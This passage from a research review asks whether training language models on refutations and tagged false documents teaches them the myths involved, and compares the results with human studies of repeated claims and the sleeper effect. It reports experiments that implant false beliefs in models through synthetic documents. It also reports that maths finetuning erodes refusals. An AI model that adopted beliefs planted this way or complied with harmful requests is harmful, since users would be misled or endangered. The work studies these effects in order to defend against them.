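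These models are tiny by current standards, and the same scorer labelled the training text and judged the output, so the results would miss any offence it could not detect. The study lists falsehoods among the things people do not want models to imitate, but it tested only toxicity, personal information and Python coding style. False claims would probably be harder to label, because a classifier can often recognise an insult from the words alone but needs knowledge of the brain to recognise that the 10% figure is wrong.

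### Web addresses as labels

Most pretraining corpora record the web address of each page, which can serve as a label without extra annotation. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source's domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They excluded the domain name from the loss. During the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, the model trained on documents without domain names.

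The main model had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 160 billion tokens, with each document labelled with its web address. It averaged 56.7 over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average, so the benefit came from grouping documents by source and did not depend on the meaning of the site names.

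The cooldown was essential. A model that trained only on documents with addresses averaged 50.3 when the researchers tested it without addresses. On a test of common sense, its score fell from 64.8 to 37.2. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a related weakness in models trained on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the type of text from a short unlabelled prompt, and the gap closed as prompts became longer. Questions about myths are usually short, so this weakness may be greatest for them.

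TruthfulQA was one of the ten benchmarks, so this study did measure false claims, although that was not its main purpose.

| Model size (weights) | Corpus | TruthfulQA, ordinary pretraining | TruthfulQA, with addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
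| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

Addresses raised the score at one model size and lowered it at the other three. With about 800 questions, a score near 37 has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain most of these differences. The gain on C4 is too large to explain this way, but each result comes from a single training run.

The scores are also hard to interpret because weaker models sometimes did better. The ordinary 1.6-billion-weight model scored 39.1 after 16 billion tokens and 35.2 after 160 billion. The model without a cooldown scored 41.0 on TruthfulQA despite having the worst average. This fits the early finding that models repeat more misconceptions as they learn their training text better, so a higher score at these sizes does not necessarily show better knowledge.

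Gao and colleagues also tried choosing a label at the time of use. They put an invented web address that sounded like a fact-checking site in front of the TruthfulQA questions, and the score of the model trained with addresses rose by 1.6 points, from 38.5 to 40.1. But the same address raised the score of the ordinary model, which had never trained with addresses as labels, by 1.9 points. This test therefore gives no sign that conditional pretraining made the label more effective. The choice of address did matter on a common-sense test without worked examples, where the address of a trivia site raised the labelled model's score from 54.7 to 60.9 and the address of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6.

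### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with rewriting. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks or the history. Text that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and essays that explain why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a tag at random positions in harmful passages, so that the tags made up 5% of the passages' length.

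Each model had 1.7 billion weights. After pretraining, the researchers finetuned it to refuse harmful requests, and then finetuned it again on school maths problems, which tends to weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the second finetuning.

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
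| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |
| The full method, including tags | About 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, filtering out discussion of AI roughly halved misaligned answers. The two filters differed in what they removed and how much, so neither result shows what filtering out myths would do.

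Training the model to predict the tag also makes it possible to steer the model as it writes. A program can check how probable the tag is after each candidate continuation and discard the half that make the tag most probable. Some of the final drop to about 8% may come from this steering. The same method could in principle detect a myth as the model begins to write it. It would not work with Gao and colleagues' addresses, because the loss skipped them, so the model was not trained to predict them.

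None of these tests covered false claims. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning and harmful requests, and the scores rated harm instead of truth. But one of the rewriting rules is relevant to refutations. Maini and colleagues told the rewriting model to put any disclaimer before the sensitive idea and to make every sentence safe when read alone. "We only use 10% of our brains. This is false." breaks this rule, while "It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains" follows it. The argument from the training loss also supports putting the marker first.

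### How far a claim stays behind its tag

Labels work on myths only if the claims a model learns from labelled text don't affect its answers when the label is absent. Sutradhar and Roger measured this by finetuning Qwen3-8B on false documents, each preceded by a tag stating its claim. They excluded the tag from the loss.

When the model was trained only on these documents, the tag did little to limit its belief in the claims to prompts that included the tag. Its belief score was 0.56 without the tag, about the same as the best score with it (0.57). Larger training steps raised the score without the tag to 0.67 and 0.77. The researchers therefore added ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers, with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim. These made up about 6% of the final training examples. In a separate test of step size, belief without the tag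 stayed at the untrained model's level with the smallest steps and rose with larger ones.

This suggests that a corpus needs unlabelled text, much like Gao and colleagues' cooldown, to show the model how to behave without the label. The ordinary instructions did not have to contradict the false claims, though someone building a pretraining corpus would have plenty of text that contradicts them.

Training also weakened the models' internal sign of falsehood for statements outside the tag, though it almost eliminated it only for those inside. Sutradhar and Roger decoded the middle layers after a model had read a false statement and counted how many of the top ten words meant "false" or "wrong". When the statement was in the prompt but outside the tag, the average was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Inside the tag, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero.

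To test whether a model could still tell real things from invented ones, they asked questions such as "Is orrenite real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)),

where e is the thing in question. Orrenite is a mineral that the researchers invented, and they paired it with a real one, olivine. They did the same for 24 invented things and for 24 famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. The separation is the average p(e) for the real things minus the average for the fictional or invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. No tag was present in these prompts.

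| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented things | Average p(e) for invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one claim, no tag | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained on many claims behind tags | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

All the models still recognised real things, with an average p(e) between 0.946 and 0.963 on the list paired with invented things, but those trained on synthetic documents accepted more invented things as real. The tagged model had trained on about 50 times as many synthetic documents as each single-claim model, yet it lost much less of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. The tag may not explain all of this difference, because only the tagged model's training also included ordinary instructions and documents about true facts. Even with these precautions, the tagged model gave invented things a much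 higher probability of being real than the original model did.

### Labelling compared with filtering

Labelling and filtering both begin by deciding which pages endorse a myth, so they take about the same work to set up. Using web addresses as labels requires no extra computing, but they cannot separate a refutation from an endorsement on the same site. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a topic label for each document, which took about 1,500 GPU hours, as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. The computing needed for labelling depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the total for larger models. Their 8-billion-parameter model took 3,905 GPU hours to train on half as much text, and labelling that text would have added about a fifth. Korbak and colleagues note that a classifier can be much smaller than the model in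 training, and that later work got good results on toxicity by labelling only part of the data. Filtering also saves the computing that would have been used to train on the removed pages.

A classifier's mistakes can affect filtering and labelling differently. Suppose the classifier mistakes 160 of the 400 refutations in the invented corpus for endorsements. A filter deletes them, while labelling puts them under "debunked". Filtering leaves the same 440 texts that labelling marks "reliable", so an ideal predictor gives the same answers under either method if the user always includes that label. Without a label, the labelled model asserts the myth in 63% of the texts it begins with "We", while the filtered model never does. Endorsements that the classifier misses cause the same problem under both methods, since they survive the filter or get the "reliable" label. Mistakes may do more harm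 when a label is nearly always right, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model absorbed the occasional errors under a mostly reliable tag.

Labels can also lose their effect during later training. Maini and colleagues kept a small share of tagged examples in their finetuning data so that the model would keep interpreting the tag. Compliance after the maths problems was about 8% when they had used the tag since pretraining, and about 30% when they added it only during finetuning. Gao and colleagues' addresses still had an effect after 16 billion tokens without them, but they did not study how addresses interact with the finetuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Filtering avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a label, although the model could still learn the myth from later training text.

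The only direct comparison of labelling and filtering on false claims is close to a tie. Gao and colleagues trained one model with addresses and another on only the 70% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest. The filtered model scored 37.8 on TruthfulQA, compared with 38.5 for the model with addresses and 35.2 for a model with neither. The corpus had already been filtered with the same classifier, so the second filter had less to remove. An ordinary model with 50% more training text also scored 37.8.

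A less precise filter discards more useful text. In the invented corpus, a filter that removes every page mentioning the 10% figure leaves only the 200 plain texts, so the model learns that people use all of their brains but not that many believe otherwise. A filter that removes only endorsements also keeps the 400 refutations, which contain the claim and often explain why it is wrong. Labelling keeps the 600 endorsements as well, which may teach the model how believers phrase and defend the myth. That is useful for recognising the myth in a new form, but Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that some of what a model learns from labelled text will also affect its answers when the label is absent.

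## Where the human analogy holds and where it breaks down

A model that asserts a myth when the label marking it as false is missing resembles a person who remembers a claim but forgets the refutation. The causes may differ, because the person stored the refutation and later failed to retrieve it, while the model may have learned the claim in a way that never depended much on the label.

People and models are alike in outcome if the same change in a text moves their answers in the same direction, and alike in mechanism if the same kind of process causes that movement. A corpus builder who wants to rely on human results needs the mechanisms to be alike, because that is a reason to expect people and models to agree in the next experiment too. Similar outcomes only describe experiments that researchers have already run.

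| Point of comparison | A person reading | A model in training | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains | Memories of the claim, the verdict and the occasion | Changes to weights that serve all text | Possibly mechanism |
| Number of exposures | One to a few dozen in experiments | Often thousands of documents | Outcome |
| Who directs attention | The reader | The developer, in advance | None |
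| Memory for the source | Comes loose from the claim | No separate record | Outcome |
| Fading over time | Within days or weeks | Only through further training | Weak |
| Effect of labels | Strong at first, then weaker | Depends on the rest of the corpus | Outcome |
| Prior knowledge | Protects partly | Protects partly | Outcome |
| Measure of belief | Ratings and inferences | Answers, probabilities and decisions | Shared problem of method |

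### What the comparison can support

The referential theory, in the first row, is the best candidate for a shared mechanism. It holds that repetition strengthens connections in a person's memory, and training also strengthens associations in a model, such as the one between "we only use" and "10%". Ye and colleagues add that people who read a statement without judging it may implicitly assume that it is true, so the strengthened connections mostly support it. Next-token prediction also involves no judgement, and it raises the probability of "10%" whatever the writer thinks of the claim. If the theory is right, people and models both learn which ideas go together more readily than they learn whether a claim is true. But the theory is only one of several explanations of the human effect.

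Exposure counts are hard to compare between people and models. In Hassan and Barber's experiment, one exposure produced half of the rise in belief that 27 exposures did. Slocum and colleagues' model typically took up a false claim only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In both cases, additional exposures have less and less effect. In the model, this happens because the loss gradient for a token shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1. Psychologists have not settled why the human curve flattens, so its similar shape is not evidence of a similar cause.

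Readers can skim a page they distrust, argue with it or stop reading. When experimenters ask people to judge each statement's truth on first reading, the illusory truth effect almost disappears. A model in pretraining can't respond in these ways, because the developer decides beforehand which texts it trains on and which tokens count towards the loss. The nearest equivalent to asking people to judge truth is changing the training task. Kassner and Schütze finetuned their model to label sentences true or false, and it began to handle unseen negations correctly.

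People forget corrections as time passes, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again, so a test a year after training should give the same result as one a minute after. The human finding that belief in a myth gradually returns over three weeks therefore has no direct counterpart in models. Later training may weaken what a model has learned, though Tian and Rizoiu found that training on unrelated text did not remove the false capitals their model had learned.

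Prior knowledge protects both people and language models from repeated falsehoods, but unreliably. Repetition does not consistently raise people's belief in very implausible statements, and Slocum and colleagues found implausible claims the hardest to implant in models. But people still accept some claims that contradict what they know, and the models that Churina and colleagues trained gave up common facts more readily than specialised ones.

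People and models pose the same measurement problem, because an answer to a direct question may not predict how either will use the claim elsewhere. The problem is easier to address in models, because a developer can start from one set of weights, train one copy with the refutations and another without them, and compare the two. A psychologist can't observe the same person both with and without having read a flyer. However, a model that has been through pretraining has already learned the famous myths, and a comparison from scratch requires two full pretraining runs.

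### Fluency and weight updates

Fluency, the most common explanation of the illusory truth effect, does not transfer to language model training. It is a feeling of ease that changes belief only when a person judges a statement and treats that ease as evidence.

A weight update makes certain tokens more probable in certain contexts, and it happens before anyone asks the model about the claim. It involves no judgement and no feeling of ease that the model could trace to its cause.

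Researchers could measure the probability a trained model gives a sentence in place of ease, since the model gives a sentence it has often seen a higher probability than a new one. This would work like fluency only if the model's judgment of the sentence depended on that probability. But a model can predict "10%" almost with certainty after "It is a myth that we only use" and still answer no when a user asks whether the claim is true. The effects of repetition within a prompt are a little closer to fluency, because the model processes the statement and then judges it, but Griffin and colleagues could not tell whether anything like ease was responsible.

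### A message that outlives its cue

The sleeper effect, from research on persuasion, is a closer human parallel than fluency. A discounting cue is a reason to distrust a message, such as an unreliable author or a note saying that the message is false. In the sleeper effect, a message with a discounting cue becomes more persuasive over time because the cue's influence fades faster than the influence of the message's content.

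Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield named the sleeper effect in 1949, after studying propaganda films that the US Army had shown to soldiers during the Second World War. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen a film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers suggested that the soldiers had forgotten the source sooner than the content. Hovland and Weiss weakened this explanation in 1951, when they found that most people could still name an untrustworthy source after a delay. They proposed instead that the source and the message become dissociated, so that people no longer think of the source when they think of the message.

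Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, offered a third account, differential decay. The message and the cue act like two communications that push opinion in opposite directions, and the cue's push fades sooner. A simple way to write this is

A(t) = M·e^(−at) − C·e^(−bt),

where A(t) is the change in agreement t weeks after reading, M and C are the initial strengths of the message and the cue, and a and b are the rates at which they fade. Suppose that M and C are both 1, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5. Agreement does not change at first, because the cue cancels the message. After four weeks it is 0.53 higher than it would have been without the message, and after 20 weeks it is only 0.14 higher. The same message without a cue would have raised agreement by 1, 0.67 and 0.14 at those times.

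In this example, the cue either helps or does nothing, because the message never persuades more with the cue than without it. But people who read the message with the cue end up agreeing with the message more than people who read nothing. Whether the cue worked depends on whether we compare these readers with people who read the message alone or with people who read nothing, as in the debate over whether corrections backfire.

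### How well the sleeper effect has replicated

Evidence for the sleeper effect, a delayed increase in agreement after a discounting cue, is poor except under one set of conditions. Gillig and Greenwald ran seven tests with 656 people in 1974 and never found an increase. Gruder and colleagues found one in 1978, when participants underlined the main arguments in an article against the four-day working week, then read a note calling the article false, then rated how far they trusted the article's source.

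Pratkanis and colleagues tried to find out which of these steps mattered. In 16 computerised experiments with 478 people, they tested for the effect 26 times and found it five times, four of them when the cue came after the message. Some of the successes did not hold up. An almost exact repeat of the experiment with the largest effect found only a small, nonsignificant increase. Averaged over all the tests, agreement rose slightly when the cue came after the message, but not when the cue came before or with it.

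They then repeated the original 1978 study with a six-week delay. Agreement rose significantly when the note followed the full article and fell slightly, but not significantly, when the note came first. When the note followed a shortened article, agreement rose less, and the increase was not significant.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. The table shows the average change in agreement, in standard deviations, between the first test and a later one.

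| What participants read | Change in agreement | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 | 47 |
| Message without any cue | −0.11 | 17 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 | 72 |
| No message | +0.08 | 13 |

Agreement rose as much among people who had read no message as among those who had read a discredited one, so on average the discredited message gained no influence. It lost less influence than a trusted message did, which researchers call a relative sleeper effect.

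The average combines conditions that gave different results. When the cue followed the message and participants were able and motivated to think about the message, agreement rose by about 0.25, significantly more than without a message. This was true for messages that participants read more than once, topics that affected them, and topics they already knew something about. The result held when Kumkale and Albarracín left out the 12 experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues. When the cue came first, agreement did not rise in any of these conditions.

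These estimates still need caution. The typical study had only 27 people in its discounting-cue group, too few to detect a small effect. The rise was largest where the message had changed opinions least at first. Kumkale and Albarracín interpret this as a sign that both message and cue were strong, but acknowledge that it may be partly a statistical necessity, since a low first score leaves more room for a rise. Direct statements that a message was false led to a larger rise (0.22) than untrustworthy sources did (0.02), but all of those statements came after the message, so the effect of the kind of cue is hard to separate from the effect of its position.

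Newer work has found similar patterns in news headlines. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues with Chinese participants. Openers such as "Shocking!" made true health claims less believable at first. Belief then rose over two weeks, or 54 days in one experiment, even when the researchers reminded participants of the opener. This rise would not have been expected from the earlier research, because the cue came before the claim. Some of it may be the ordinary effect of repetition, since participants had read the claims before.

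Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested three versions of a warning on false political headlines with 541 people. A warning before the headline greatly reduced belief at first and stopped people from favouring headlines that suited their politics. Two weeks later, belief had risen again and the political bias had returned. This rise is consistent with either a sleeper effect or a correction that has worn off, and is not enough to tell which occurred.

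### How far the parallel reaches into training

Studies of the sleeper effect resemble one training experiment more closely than they resemble studies of refutations. The messages in the sleeper effect studies averaged 510 words and nearly all argued for one side only, whereas a refutation states a claim briefly and then argues against it. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents, which declared themselves false and then supported a claim for hundreds of tokens, are much more like the discredited messages. Their warnings did little to stop the model from learning plausible claims. Similarly, in the studies that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, readers of a discredited message agreed with it more than people who had read no message, by 0.19 standard deviations immediately and 0.30 later. Larger experiments on refutations have found no such gap, even after a week.

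The parallel therefore gives more reason to worry about hoaxes reprinted under a warning than about short corrections. The outcomes are similar, but the analogy breaks down over where the warning appears. Slocum and colleagues put theirs at the top, which seems to protect human readers from a later rise in belief.

Late warnings are a problem for both people and language models, and the mechanisms may overlap. In training, a verdict that follows a claim cannot affect the loss on the claim's words. *The continued influence effect and situation models* proposes a similar hypothesis for people. Readers who know about a source's credibility from the start build it into their understanding of an event, while those who learn of it afterwards store it separately, with a temporary link to the event that weakens over time. However, while that link lasts, readers can go back and revise what they believed.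 Next-token prediction does not revisit the claim in light of the verdict unless the same text or a related one comes up again in training.

For people, much depends on whether they remember the correction. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) reports that people who confidently recognised a headline as corrected kept their more accurate beliefs, while less confident recognition was associated with smaller gains and sometimes losses. Kemp et al. (2024) found that repeating fake news could improve memory for both the fake news and its correction, but made memory less accurate when participants could not remember that a correction had followed.

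A person who forgets a correction loses its protection, but a language model may not need to remember that a claim was tagged as unreliable in order to discount it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model relied less on definitions with an unreliable tag, even though a probe could not detect which tag a definition had carried.

### "Corrections are safe for people, so refutations are safe for training"

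This inference has three steps:

1. People who read a refutation do not end up believing the myth more than people who never read it.
2. A refutation in a training corpus contains the same words.
3. Training on it therefore does not make a model more likely to endorse the myth.

The first step is mostly right, with exceptions such as denials from people with a stake in the matter. The second is true, but the third does not follow from it, because the same words can produce different learning.

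A person who reads "We only use 10% of our brains. This is false." uses the second sentence to understand that the writer rejects the first. A language model trains on the first sentence the same way it would on a page that asserts the myth. Good reading comprehension doesn't remove this difference. Slocum and colleagues' models recognised the documents as false when asked about them, but had still learned the claims.

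Repairing the argument would require evidence that what a model learns from a marked claim affects it only when the marker is present. Experiments suggest that this depends on the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that what the model learned leaked only slightly beyond the tag when other text showed which tag to distrust. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on tagged false documents alone, it believed the claims about as strongly without the tag as with it.

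The conclusion may still be true for ordinary corpora. Jia and colleagues found that models were less likely to endorse medical claims that a larger share of documents opposed. But that evidence comes from models and doesn't depend on studies of how people respond to flyers.

### "Repetition misleads people, so refutations must mislead models"

The opposite inference has a longer chain:

1. Repetition makes statements seem truer to people.
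2. A refutation repeats the myth.
3. Refutations therefore make myths seem truer to people.
4. Refutations therefore make models more likely to endorse myths.

This argument fails at its third step, before it reaches models. Its first step concerns statements that people see without being told whether they are true. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, statements marked as false ended up seeming less true than new ones. The larger experiments on myth corrections found that reading a correction caused no lasting increase in belief in the myth, compared with not reading one. Taken as a whole, the human evidence does not show the effect that the argument extends to models.

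Without the third step, one could still reasonably hypothesize that people escape harm because they use the verdict, while models cannot. But the research on human repetition would no longer support this hypothesis, which would have to rest on how training works. The training loss gives it only partial support. In the two-weight model, a refutation raised the probability of "10%" in unmarked text, but by much less when the model already gave the claim a high probability after the marker.

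"Must" is also too strong because the model trains on the whole page. A refutation that explains the error includes the evidence against the myth as well as the myth's wording, so training on it could, on balance, make the model either more or less likely to repeat the myth.
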